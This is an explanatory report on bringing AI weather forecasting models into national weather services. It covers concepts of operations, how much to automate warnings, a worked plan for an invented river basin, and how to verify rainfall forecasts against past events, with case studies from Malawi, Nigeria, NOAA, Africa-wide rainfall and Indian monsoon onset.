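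The agency then has to ask the users what they need. In Malawi's pilot with the Bris model, researchers from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway) held interviews, focus groups and storyboarding sessions. They discussed expectations with the country's forecasters from the start, according to *Democratizing Weather Forecasting in Least Developed Countries through AI-Based Weather Prediction*, by Abdel-Fattah, Østvand and colleagues. Malawi's weather service also had priorities that a new forecast model does not address. *Bris and Forecast-in-a-Box*, by Østvand, Futsæter and colleagues, lists better observations, starting with instrument maintenance, and tools that connect forecasts to their likely impacts.

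The description of current practice includes informal habits. If the night forecaster always telephones the dam operator before issuing a flood warning, that call belongs in the document, because a faster system could easily bypass it. The description of proposed practice explains what will change during a shift. IEEE also recommends recording which changes the agency considered and rejected, and why, so that nobody has to repeat the discussion later.

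For each input, the document names the supplier, the usual arrival time and the effect of losing it. Malawi's system runs on affordable local hardware, but *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Carton de Wiart, Cook and colleagues, 2026) identifies one outside dependency, the ECMWF analysis from which each forecast starts. If the internet connection fails, the computer still works but has no new analysis to start from.

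Operating limits set out when the agency will not rely on the system. *AI for EW4All in Malawi*, by the directors of the two weather services, Mtilatila and Skålin, reported that early results from Bris were comparable to those of ECMWF's models. Bris seemed to forecast normal conditions well, but its forecasts of extremes needed improvement. During heavy rain in December 2025, it appeared to spread the rain over too wide an area, and its winds may have been too weak. A CONOPS based on these results could allow Bris to be used for everyday forecasts but not, for now, as a basis for heavy-rain warnings.

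Staffing covers the people who keep the system running as well as those who read its forecasts. The pilot's plan, CREWS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4All)* (2025), was a funding proposal to an international initiative for warning systems in poorer countries. Its budget included USD 126,000 for 1,751 hours of work by MET Norway staff, roughly a year's work for one person, and USD 15,000 for about four technical staff in Malawi over six months. A service taking over such a system would need to know who would do MET Norway's share of the work.

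A fallback is useful only if it can keep running through whatever stopped the main system. When Cyclone Jude hit southern Malawi on 11 March 2025, a power shortage kept the weather service from running COSMO, its regional physics-based model. An AI model in the same building would have stopped too unless it had backup power. But Østvand and colleagues found that a desktop computer can produce a ten-day forecast with the AI model Bris in 19 minutes, so the service might need backup power for only a small machine.

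Conditions for withdrawal specify which events would make the agency stop using the system and who makes that decision. The agency should agree on them before launch, because managers will find it harder to admit that a system should be withdrawn once they have praised it in public.

### How much to automate

The most important choice in a CONOPS is how much the software may do before a person makes a decision. There are four broad levels.

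| Level | What the software does | What the forecaster does | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Shows AI output beside other models | Weighs the evidence and writes the forecast | Warnings with hours or days of notice |
| Editable default | Fills in the forecast from AI output | Changes it where necessary | Routine forecasts, if staff have time to edit |
| Supervised products | Publishes forecasts on a schedule | Watches, corrects and can stop them | Frequent forecasts for many places, where an error costs little |
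| Automatic warnings | Sends a warning when the output crosses a threshold | Reviews or cancels it afterwards | Hazards that leave seconds or a few minutes |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that NOAA's forecasters can consult the agency's AI models whenever they want, and quoted NOAA scientist Jacob Carley calling them "another tool in the forecaster's toolbox". When AI models serve as guidance, one bad run does limited damage because forecasters can compare it with other models. The National Hurricane Center also had time to learn about the new tools. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the center's science officer described 2025 as a season of experimentation that included thorough verification.

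Busy forecasters can ignore guidance. The US Storm Prediction Center has introduced machine-learning tools for tornadoes, hail, severe wind and wildfires. Harrison, Jirak and Marsh (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance*, report that several challenges may have slowed forecasters' adoption of these tools. An accurate model won't help unless someone has decided when in the shift forecasters should look at it.

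An editable default solves that problem, since every forecast begins with the AI output. It also saves time, because a forecaster with twenty minutes can spend all of them on the one valley where the model is usually wrong. But people tend to leave a default alone, especially on a busy night, and the official forecast can gradually become the AI forecast without anyone deciding that it should. In the United States, that change could also affect the model's legal classification. Forecasters who rarely make a forecast from scratch may also lose the skill that the fallback depends on.

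Supervised products make sense when there are too many forecasts to write by hand. A service might publish hourly temperatures for 400 towns, and an error of two degrees in one town's forecast would do little harm. Supervision can become nominal, though, because one forecaster checking all 400 in an hour would have nine seconds for each. The software therefore has to flag suspicious forecasts, such as a temperature above the local record, and the forecaster needs a quick way to stop publication.

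Automatic warnings go out faster than warnings a person has to approve, and they can go out overnight from an office that has no night shift. Japan automates its earthquake early warnings because strong shaking can arrive within seconds, though it uses conventional calculations on seismometer readings, not AI. But a false alarm can also reach everyone before a person has seen it. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Activity* (Roebber, 2022), a report for the US National Weather Service, called it "extremely risky, and ill-advised" to go directly from model output to decisions with little or no human intervention. The report predates the AI weather models now in operation, and such models have become much more accurate since. But people making decisions still need to understand a tool's strengths and biases, which was Roebber's reason for the warning.

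Warning time is the best starting point for choosing a level. If a forecaster needs ten minutes to review a warning, the review takes up less than 1% of a 24-hour warning time but two-thirds of a 15-minute one. An agency gains almost nothing by skipping the review for heavy rain a day ahead. For a flash flood in a steep valley, it may have to skip the review and accept more false alarms so that it can warn people sooner.

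Errors often differ in how much harm they do, so one system can have different levels of automation for different actions. An agency might let software send a flash flood alert but require a person to cancel one, because a needless evacuation usually does much less harm than a missed flood. The level can also depend on who receives the warning, since a dam operator can cope with more false alarms than a city can.

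Staff shortages push agencies towards automation, and sometimes they have no alternative. But a service with a single forecaster at night could have the AI model wake a colleague instead of alerting the public. This would delay a warning by a few minutes and interrupt the colleague's sleep.

### A draft for one river basin

The draft below is for an invented national weather service and an invented river, the Tavra. The river's basin has three districts and 40 rain gauges, and the only radar covers the lower district. The service issues a heavy-rain warning when it expects at least 100 mm of rain within 24 hours anywhere in a district. It wants an AI rainfall model to support these warnings.

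1. *Purpose.* The model helps forecasters recognise heavy rain in the Tavra basin earlier. District officers need 12 hours to open shelters and move people off the flood plain. Current warnings often give them six.
2. *Users and decisions.* At 06:00 and 18:00 the duty forecaster decides whether to issue a warning for the next 24 hours. The flood centre and the district officers act on the warning. They and the public do not see the AI output.
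3. *Current practice.* The forecaster compares a regional physics-based model with ECMWF's forecast, then checks satellite images, gauges and radar.
4. *Proposed practice.* The forecaster also reads the AI model's rainfall totals and notes in the log whether they changed the decision.
5. *Level of automation.* The model provides guidance only. The software cannot send, change or cancel a warning.
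6. *Inputs.* Each run starts from ECMWF's latest analysis, which arrives over the internet.
7. *Operating limits.* Forecasters use the model only for 24-hour rainfall totals in the three districts. They do not use it for short cloudbursts, tropical cyclones, wind or river levels. They ignore any run that started from an analysis more than 12 hours old, and they never cancel a warning because of the AI model alone.
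8. *Staffing.* A forecaster trained on this model is on duty at all hours, and an engineer is on call. The head of forecasting is responsible for the system.
9. *Fallback.* If the run has not arrived half an hour before a decision, the forecaster decides without it. The service maintains all its current methods, keeps a generator for the forecast office and practises a shift without AI once a month.
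10. *Withdrawal.* The head of forecasting suspends the model if more than three runs arrive late in a month, if it misses two heavy-rain events in a season that the existing guidance caught, or if anyone changes the model or its input without a new test.
11. *Budget.* The service has money for the trial and three years of operation, including half an engineer's post and a replacement computer.

The draft adds the level of automation and the budget to the basic nine items, because both are easy to leave vague. It omits the accuracy figures the model has to meet, which the service should set in a test plan before it sees any results.

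The model serves as guidance for a forecaster because heavy rain is rare and 24 hours of notice leaves time for review. Suppose the basin has eight heavy-rain days a year. If the model wrongly predicted heavy rain on only 4% of the other 357 days, automatic warnings would produce about 14 false alarms a year and at most eight correct warnings. District officers would soon stop opening the shelters. A forecaster could remove some of those false alarms by spending a few minutes comparing the model with satellite images and other guidance.

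IEEE also asks for scenarios, which describe step by step how people would use the system in particular circumstances. They should cover normal operation, heavy workloads, exceptions and partial failures. A normal scenario for the Tavra might begin at 17:40 on a Sunday. The AI run shows 130 mm in the upper district, where there is no radar, but the regional model shows only 50 mm. The forecaster confirms that the analysis is six hours old and sees storms growing upstream in the satellite images. The warning goes out at 18:00, and the forecaster logs that the AI output influenced the decision.

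In another version, the internet connection fails at 15:00 and the AI run never arrives. Under the draft, the forecaster then uses the existing methods. But the regional model needs data from a global model to describe the weather at the edges of its area, and those data arrive over the same connection. The satellite images may too. The service has found this flaw in its fallback before buying anything, and can now add a second connection to the plan.

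Scenarios work better when the people they describe take part. At a workshop in Brussels in December 2025, WMO helped organise a role-playing exercise on using AI in floods, according to the slides in EC JRC and WMO's *Model Training & Operational Deployment* (2025). The Tavra service could run a similar exercise in an afternoon with its own forecasters and district officers.

### What agencies have published

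Nigeria has announced the most complete set of planning documents. The Nigerian Meteorological Agency (NiMet) set up an AI team in January 2026 to identify uses and standards and to bring AI tools into its forecasting. In June, its director general, Charles Anosike, said at a WMO side event that the agency had developed terms of reference, standard operating procedures, an operational framework with phased milestones, and documented use cases. *NiMet Advances AI Weather Forecasting With MeteoAI Rollout Strategy*, a report by the aviation news site Nigerian Flight Deck, adds that NiMet was developing a platform called MeteoAI while still comparing AI models and affordable computers.

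An agency is right to write down its use cases before choosing a model, especially when it has many potential suppliers. The Nigerian newspaper Leadership lists NiMet partnerships with AIM for Scale, Ignitia, Tomorrow.io and the Korean and Chinese weather services. In June NiMet also agreed to work more closely with China on MAZU, an AI warning platform, according to Nigerian Flight Deck's *MAZU Platform to Strengthen Nigeria's AI Weather Early Warning System*. Written use cases would let NiMet judge all these offers against the same needs.

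However, NiMet does not appear to have published the documents, so outsiders can't tell whether they include limits, a fallback or conditions for withdrawal. SOPs written before the choice of a model can cover how to compare candidates, but not yet what the night shift should do when the chosen one fails. In late July NiMet (2026) still described the team's task as exploring uses of AI.

Much more information is public about Malawi. The CREWS plan sets out the activities and budget of a six-month pilot, including parallel runs of Bris and a conventional model. The partners have also presented the system's design, run times and early weaknesses. However, the plan is a funding proposal and lacks several parts of a CONOPS, including a minimum accuracy for Bris and conditions for stopping.

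MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* (2025) announced the end of the pilot in October 2025. The system has run at the Malawian service since February 2026, and forecasters there have begun sending feedback. WMO now lists the project as completed in June 2026. Its project page, *Climate Risk and Early Warning Systems (CREWS)*, lists training, feedback and a roadmap for other regions as achievements, but better forecast accuracy only as an expected outcome. Østvand and colleagues also called for more systematic evaluation. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a small service can run such a model, but weak evidence that it should base warnings on one.

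*Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets three goals for NOAA's modelling office: to build the skills and computing that AI needs, to use AI throughout the prediction system, and to use it in the office's daily work. The office plans AI models for hurricanes, air quality and the ocean, and special training datasets of high-impact events. The strategy does not cover implementation plans, timelines or resources.

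The strategy is therefore a statement of direction, and each new model would still need its own CONOPS. Its requirement for human oversight and final approval applies to AI tools that help staff write text and software, so it does not settle who approves a forecast. Redmon (2025), in slides from NOAA's Center for Artificial Intelligence, came closer to operational questions by listing what is needed to move AI models into service: good data, performance monitoring, reliability and security, and help for forecasters in interpreting the output.

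| Agency | Public | Announced or still to come |
|---|---|---|
| NiMet, Nigeria | The AI team's task and the names of the planning documents | The documents' contents; the choice of model |
| Malawi's weather service and partners | Pilot plan, budget, system design and early results | Further training; more systematic evaluation; refinement with local data |
| NOAA's modelling office | Goals and planned areas of work to 2031 | Implementation plans, timelines and resources |

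### How to recognise a weak CONOPS

Agencies often make the mistake of choosing a model first and looking for a need afterwards. Readers can check for this in the section on alternatives. For the Tavra, serious alternatives would include more rain gauges in the upper district, a second night forecaster, or better use of ECMWF's existing forecasts. If the only alternatives are other AI models, the agency probably never asked whether it needed one. Malawi's plan named Bris from the start, but the needs it described were real: few observations, too few staff and outdated forecasting systems. An AI model could help with the outdated systems, but it would not fix the shortage of observations.

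A promise of "better forecasts of severe weather" in a concept of operations sets no limits, because it does not separate the kinds of severe weather that the developers tested from those they didn't. NOAA did better by stating at the launch of AIGFS that the model was weak on hurricane intensity, which is information a forecaster can act on.

Some documents include a fallback without explaining how it would work. For example, "Forecasters will use their professional judgement" leaves out which data they will have and whether anyone still knows how to run the old model. The simplest check is to ask the person on shift what they would do if the AI output became unavailable.

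The last warning sign is a budget that ends with the pilot. Malawi's plan provided only that the partners "may" propose a continuation phase. The country has since received a much larger sum for observations, USD 3.8 million from an international fund, according to DCCMS's *Zanyengo E-Newsletter* (2025), published by the Malawian weather service. The programme includes long-term support for operations and maintenance, according to allAfrica's *East Africa*. Better observations will help to check any forecast, but money for weather stations does not automatically pay for an AI engineer or a new computer. Nigeria has a similar gap to watch, because a government target of USD 500 million in climate-related investment, reported in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), does not give MeteoAI a running budget.

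### Fitting the document to the risk

Forecasters and developers may reasonably object that documents like this delay tools that could save lives. US federal agencies lagged behind industry in adopting AI models while budget cuts depleted their modelling expertise, according to the NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Options for framing NOAA weather and water modeling as a foundational component* (2026). An agency that has just lost its best modellers can't spare the rest for six months of paperwork. Delay also harms people if the existing warnings are poor.

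IEEE recommends that the number and detail of scenarios in a concept of operations be proportional to the project's risk and importance. Small projects can be less formal, provided they still address every part of the outline.

An experimental rainfall map that forecasters may look at but not use in warnings needs only a one-page CONOPS, which one person could write in a day. The fallback entry might be "close the map". The Tavra model supports real warnings, so its CONOPS might take four or five pages, with one scenario each for a normal day, a busy night, a late run and a lost connection. Software that warned the public by itself would need the full outline, scenarios for every kind of failure, and a review by someone outside the project. Writing that could take months, but so would building and testing the system, and the agency can do much of both at the same time.

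Managers can also limit the delay they cause by promising to answer a one-page CONOPS within a week. Developers then have less reason to avoid writing one.

Upgrades need even less, because the IEEE guide lets the writer put "no change" under any heading where the new system matches the old one. Du and colleagues want faster transitions from research to operations, and NOAA upgraded AIGFS after only seven months, so a full rewrite each time would be unrealistic. If an upgrade to the Tavra model changed only its input data, the service could revise the entries for inputs and limits, check that the fallback still worked, and mark the rest "no change".

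## Testing accuracy against past events

The Tavra draft left its accuracy figures to be set in a test plan. Once the service has set them, it runs the AI rainfall model on past dates and compares these forecasts, called hindcasts, with the weather that followed. AI models can produce decades of hindcasts quickly. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, reran four AI models over 60 years of Indian monsoons, using the same versions that an agency could put into service.

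The work has five steps:

1. *Fix the use and the pass mark.* The agency writes down the event, the decision that depends on it, and the scores the model must reach.
2. *Choose the baseline.* This is the forecast that the AI model has to beat.
3. *Choose independent observations.* They should not come from the data that the model learned from.
4. *Exclude the years used in training.* A model can look good on weather it has already seen.
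5. *Split the results by region, season and lead time.* Lead time is how far ahead the forecast looks.

An agency should choose the baseline and test period before anyone sees the results, because someone who has seen them can pick ones that make the model look better than it is, perhaps without meaning to. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) warns that anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to overrate them. Objective scores do not prevent this, since the supplier can still choose which scores, variables and periods to report. An agency that buys a model should therefore run its own test, and an agency that builds one should have someone outside the team sign the test plan.

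### The use and the pass mark

A forecast of "heavy rain tomorrow" is hard to check because people can disagree afterwards about what counted as heavy and when tomorrow began. In *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014), WMO asks services to state the area, the period and the exact threshold. For the Tavra, the event is rain at the warning threshold of 100 mm in 24 hours at any gauge in the basin. Under the plan, a forecast counts as a miss if it left district officers less than 12 hours to act.

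The same guide warns against relying on any single score, because a forecaster can improve one score while making the forecasts worse in other ways. The Tavra service might therefore require the AI model to:

- catch at least as many events as the existing guidance
- give no more than two false alarms for every event it catches
- cost less overall than the existing guidance, if a missed event costs 20 times as much as a warning.

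The figure of 20 comes from the district officers, who know what it costs to open the shelters and what happens if they stay closed during a flood.

Developers also need to know the scoring method in advance. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) applies this old argument to AI models. Suppose there is a 40% chance of 100 mm of rain and a 60% chance of none. If the score uses the squared error, the best single forecast is the average, 40 mm. If it uses the absolute error, the best forecast is 0 mm. Neither forecast would trigger a 100 mm warning, although a 40% chance of a flood may well justify one.

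### Baselines, observations and unseen years

The most useful baseline is the guidance forecasters have now, because approving the model would change that guidance. A simple reference also helps, such as climatology (the long-term average for the place and date) or persistence (the assumption that today's weather will continue). Meteorologists call improvement over a reference "skill". For scores in which zero is perfect, skill = 1 − (model's score ÷ reference's score).

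A model looks more skilful when it is compared with a weak reference forecast. When Masiwal and colleagues added the years 1965 to 1978 to their test, the models' skill appeared to rise, mainly because the reference, climatology, did worse by about a day over the longer period.

Each hindcast should also start from an analysis that forecasters would have had at the time. Reanalysis data become available several days later, so nobody could have started a real forecast from them.

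Most AI weather models were trained on ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis whose rainfall has known biases in the tropics. A model tested against ERA5 would score better for reproducing those errors. Rain gauges are better evidence, but they measure rain only at their own locations. In the Tavra's upper district, which has no radar, a correct forecast would look like a false alarm if the rain fell between two gauges. WMO's guide lets services use flood reports to fill such gaps if they explain each case.

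Testing a model on its training years, a form of data leakage, can make it look better than it is. The agency should ask the supplier which years it used for training, fine-tuning and choosing between versions. The fine-tuning data for AIFS v1.1 end in January 2023, so by late 2026 less than four years of later weather were available for testing. The agency can also test on years before 1979, which most models were not trained on, but analyses from that period are poorer because they lack satellite data.

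The agency's own choices can cause leakage too. If engineers try ten warning thresholds on the test years and keep the best one, its score is no longer a fair measure of its accuracy. They should choose the threshold using some years and test it on others.

Finally, an average over all cases can hide a local failure. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide by an international group of specialists, explains that pooled results are weighted towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather. But splitting the results leaves fewer cases in each group. If the Tavra had 40 events spread evenly over three districts, each district would have about 13. Splitting also adds comparisons, and out of 20, one would on average look significant at the 5% level by chance. The service should list its splits in the plan and use them to look for serious weaknesses, such as missing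 most storms in one district.

### What the common scores measure and hide

Root mean square error (RMSE) is a common headline score for AI weather models:

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²]

Here x is the forecast, y is the observation and N is the number of pairs. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of 50 mm counts as much as 25 errors of 10 mm. RMSE does not show whether the forecasts were too wet or too dry, and it favours cautious forecasts.

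Suppose 100 mm of rain falls at one of ten gauges and the other nine stay dry. A forecast that puts the storm at the neighbouring gauge has a root-mean-square error of 45 mm, because it is wrong at both places. A forecast of no rain scores 32 mm. A forecast of 10 mm everywhere gets the best score, 30 mm, yet only the first forecast would have alerted a forecaster to the storm.

Developers train many AI models to minimise squared error, which gives those models an advantage when they are tested on root-mean-square error (RMSE). Bröcker and colleagues ask whether training and testing on the same score is circular.

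The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) works for forecasts that give probabilities, including ensembles:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the rainfall will be z or less. The term 1(z ≥ y) is 0 when z is less than the observed amount y and 1 otherwise. The score therefore measures the gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so a lower score is better.

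For example, suppose an ensemble of two members predicts 40 mm and 80 mm, and 100 mm falls. F is 0 below 40 mm, 0.5 between 40 and 80 mm, and 1 above 80 mm. The CRPS is 0.5² × 40 + 1² × 20 = 30 mm. For a single forecast of 60 mm, the CRPS is the size of the error, 40 mm.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) favors forecasts that state their uncertainty accurately, but agencies usually average it over all days. Most days in the Tavra basin bring little rain, so a model could improve its average score by predicting drizzle better without predicting floods any better.

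Because a warning is a yes-or-no decision, the service also needs to count how often the model correctly predicted whether an event would happen. A hit is an event the model predicted, and a miss is one it did not. A false alarm is a predicted event that did not happen. A correct negative is a day when the model predicted no event and none occurred.

| Score | Formula | Best value | What it hides |
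|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 1 | False alarms: predicting heavy rain every day gives a perfect score |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 0 | Misses: predicting only the most obvious storms gives a good score |
| Critical success index | hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) | 1 | Whether the errors are misses or false alarms; it also tends to fall as events get rarer |
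| Frequency bias | (hits + false alarms) ÷ (hits + misses) | 1 | Whether the predictions fell on the right days |

More elaborate scores can mislead in less obvious ways. SEEPS, a widely used rainfall score, sorts rain into dry, light and heavy according to the local climate. Taggart and Loveday (2026) showed in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* that SEEPS can favour much wetter forecasts in dry climates and much drier ones in wet climates, even when the chances of rain are the same. A developer could improve a model's SEEPS score by shifting its forecasts, without any new information about the weather.

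### A test with 40 heavy-rain events

Suppose the Tavra service tests its AI model on five rainy seasons of 200 days each, all later than the model's training data. The 1,000 days include 40 heavy-rain events, or eight a year.

| | Existing guidance | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 24 | 28 |
| Misses | 16 | 12 |
| False alarms | 36 | 62 |
| Correct negatives | 924 | 898 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.70 |
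| False alarm ratio | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Critical success index | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Frequency bias | 1.50 | 2.25 |

The AI model has a better hit rate than the existing guidance but a worse critical success index, because it correctly predicts four more events but gives 26 more false alarms. The share of correct forecasts is not a useful measure here, because a system that never predicted heavy rain would be right on 96% of days, compared with 94.8% for the existing guidance and 92.6% for the AI model.

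To choose between the two, the service has to compare the cost of a warning with the cost of a miss. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on six-hour rainfall forecasts, uses a standard formula for the average expense per forecast:

E = [(hits + false alarms) × C + misses × L] ÷ N

C is the cost of acting on a warning, and L is the loss when an event comes without one. Over the 1,000 days, the existing guidance costs 60C + 16L and the AI model costs 90C + 12L. The AI model is cheaper only if 4L is more than 30C, so a missed event must cost more than 7.5 times as much as acting on a warning.

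If opening the shelters costs $100,000 and a missed event costs $2 million, relying on the existing guidance costs $38 million over the five seasons and relying on the AI model costs $33 million. If a missed event costs only $500,000, the existing guidance is cheaper, at $14 million compared with $15 million for the AI model.

These simplified sums assume that a warning prevents the whole loss and that a false alarm costs no more than the shelters. They leave out the forecasters' check, which would stop some false alarms, and the loss of trust caused by those that still go out.

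Officials who do not want to put a price on deaths can instead say how many extra false alarms they would accept to catch one more flood. In this example, the number is 6.5.

The AI model meets the test plan's requirements for hits and cost but gives too many false alarms, 2.2 for every hit. The service should not relax the limit after seeing this result. It could instead raise the threshold at which the model signals heavy rain, for example from 100 mm to 110 mm, using some seasons to choose the new threshold and others to test it.

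Forty events are also too few to show that the AI model detects heavy rain more often than the existing guidance. Both systems were tested on the same events, so the service can compare them one event at a time. Suppose both caught the same 21 events and missed the same nine. Of the other ten, the AI model caught seven and the existing guidance caught three.

Only those last ten events help to separate the two. If the systems were equally good, each of the ten would be like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as seven to three, in either direction, is:

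p = 2 × (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.34

This calculation is called an exact McNemar test. Two equally good systems would produce a gap this large about a third of the time. If the same proportions continued, the service would need about 120 events, or 15 years of data, before p fell below 0.05. WMO's guide suggests a sample of about 100 cases but says there may not be enough severe weather events to reach that number.

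The rise in false alarms is better established. Even if the two systems never gave a false alarm on the same day, a split of 62 to 36 would have a p-value of about 0.01, and any overlap would make the p-value smaller. But the test treats each day as independent, and wet days often come in runs, so these p-values somewhat overstate the evidence.

The service could find more events by adding nearby basins with a similar climate, testing older years, or running a second test at 50 mm. Each option would make the sample larger but the test less like the decision the service faces. Record-breaking events need separate tests because even 15 years of data may contain none.

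### Rainfall forecasts across Africa

In *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) compared rainfall forecasts for Africa from three Google DeepMind models with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the IFS. GraphCast makes a single forecast, while GenCast and FGN make ensembles. No rainfall record for Africa is fully reliable, so the team scored the models against each of three datasets that combine satellite and gauge measurements: IMERG, RFEv2 and CHIRPS.

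The team first corrected every model in the same way. For each forecast amount, they estimated how much rain had followed similar forecasts in the same climate zone. This turned even GraphCast's single figure into a set of probabilities. They fitted the correction on some years, tested it on others, and calculated CRPS for forecasts one to nine days ahead. The results show how good each model could be after local correction, so the ranking might differ for a service that used the raw output.

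GraphCast and FGN had a median gain of about 5% over the IFS, which was fairly consistent across seasons, lead times and datasets. But the median includes only the grid cells where the difference was statistically significant. These were usually more than half of all cells with IMERG and about a quarter or fewer with CHIRPS, so the typical gain across the whole continent was probably smaller.

The split results are more useful to an individual agency than the median:

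| Where and when | Result |
|---|---|
| Cameroon and Gabon, June to September | AI better by over 15% one day ahead, falling to 2–5% at longer lead times |
| Eastern and southern Africa, February to May and October to January | AI better by 7–10% |
| Congo Basin, all seasons | AI better by about 3–5% |
| Wet areas above 2,000 m | Little difference with IMERG and RFEv2 |
| Dry areas above 2,000 m | IFS better with RFEv2 and CHIRPS |

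The IFS may do better in the dry highlands because its grid spacing is now about 9 km, compared with about 25 km for the AI models, so it represents mountains in more detail.

The choice of observations also changed the ranking. Over wet and dry areas together, the AI models beat the IFS when tested against IMERG but showed no significant advantage when tested against RFEv2. Against CHIRPS, every model except GraphCast did worse than climatology. CHIRPS records no rain in places where the long-term average is zero, and GraphCast is more likely than the ensembles to predict a completely dry day. GraphCast's good score may therefore reflect a quirk of the dataset, and a service that tested only against CHIRPS could have chosen it for the wrong reason.

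The general analysis covered 2020 to 2025, which overlaps with the data used to fine-tune the models. For the direct comparison with the IFS, the team used only 2024 and 2025. This largely removed the risk of testing the models on data they had already seen, but it limited the test to two years. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded the work but had no role in the design or analysis, according to the paper.

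The study gives services in wet lowland areas a good reason to test these models. It is much weaker evidence for using them in flood warnings, because the team did not score heavy rain separately and ordinary rain could account for much of the 5%.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Masiwal and colleagues started from the decision of when farmers in India should plant. A farmer who sows after the first burst of rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows. The team therefore defined the local onset of the monsoon as the start of the first five-day wet spell after 2 June with at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that place. Waiting until 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala in the far south, removed about 74% of false starts. However, the definition also excludes any genuine onset in May.

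One study tested six AI models and the IFS against Indian rain gauges, with the average local date of monsoon onset as the baseline. The forecasts started twice a week from early May, so the test could detect false alarms that it would have missed if every forecast had begun just before a known onset. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, a predicted date more than three days from the actual onset counted as a false alarm.

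From 2019 to 2024, nearly all the models predicted monsoon onset more accurately than the average onset date did at lead times of up to 15 days. In the core monsoon zone, which includes much of central India, most models' errors were about two days smaller than those of the average date. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than the average date. No model was best on every measure, and six onsets per location were too few for a firm ranking. AIFS's training data ran to 2022 and so overlapped the test period, which is why the team also tested on 1965 to 1978.

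The results helped to select models for a project led by India's agriculture ministry, but practical limits mattered as well:

- FuXi-S2S could not be run quickly from the data available in real time.
- GraphCast lacked skill several weeks ahead.
- FuXi failed to predict any onset in some summers.
- GenCast needed about 100 times as much computing as the other AI models, which made it hard to test on many past years.

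That left AIFS and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with machine learning. The ministry's project blended the two models' forecasts with historical rainfall statistics and sent the results to about 38 million farmers in 2025.

The 2025 season was a fair test because neither model had trained on it. The monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled for more than two weeks, and both models captured this pattern in forecasts that started on 20 May. The table shows their scores in the core monsoon zone. The false alarm rate here is false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct negatives, so it differs from the false alarm ratio used for the Tavra.

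| Lead time | Measure | Average date | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 days | Mean error | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| 1–15 days | False alarm rate | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| 1–15 days | Miss rate | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| 16–30 days | Mean error | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| 16–30 days | False alarm rate | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| 16–30 days | Miss rate | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

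Up to 15 days ahead, both models did much better than predicting the average date. Beyond that, AIFS did worse on all three measures, while NeuralGCM had smaller errors and fewer misses. These results come from one season, which is not enough to tell whether they are typical. The scores are for the two models separately, not for the blended forecasts that farmers received, and the study did not measure whether farmers had better harvests.

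### Which scores should decide approval

Researchers disagree about which kind of score agencies should use to decide whether to adopt a model. Nath and colleagues used a standard score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), while Masiwal and colleagues designed their measures around a planting decision.

The case for decision-based scores is that a more accurate forecast does not always lead to a better decision. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with an AI ensemble on three simulated tasks: protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat, and promising wind power to the electricity grid. For each forecast, a simulated user chose the action with the lowest expected cost, and the researchers calculated what that action would actually have cost. The ranking of the two models could change even between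 similar tasks. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) criticizes RMSE as uninformative for most high-impact hazards and instead uses the measures that forecasters and agencies already apply to each hazard.

Standard scores have practical advantages, however. They use every day of data, so they can often reveal a difference in accuracy between two models sooner than a count of rare events can. They also allow agencies to compare results between countries, and WMO's designated global centres already exchange them.

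Decision-based scores need cost figures that agencies seldom have. Raeth and Ludwig could not find any weather decision already written as a cost function, so they made up plausible ones. An agency could also choose costs that favour the model it wants. For example, claiming that a missed flood costs eight times as much as a warning would be enough to justify approving the Tavra model on cost.

But standard scores also assume something about costs. Raeth and Ludwig explain that any score that rewards honest probabilities, including the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), corresponds to some set of costs. An agency that approves a model on CRPS alone accepts those assumptions without checking whether they fit its users.

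Agencies can calculate a forecast's relative economic value over a range of costs instead of depending on a single cost figure. This value is 0 for climatology and 1 for a perfect forecast. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports it alongside RMSE and CRPS. The results can differ greatly between users. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast one day ahead had value only when the cost of acting was between about 6% and 56% of the possible loss, while the ensemble had value between 1% and 89%. A fruit grower who can spend $200 to prevent a $10,000 frost loss would be spending 2% of the loss, and should act whenever the chance of frost is above 2%. With results like these, the grower would benefit from the ensemble but not from the single forecast.

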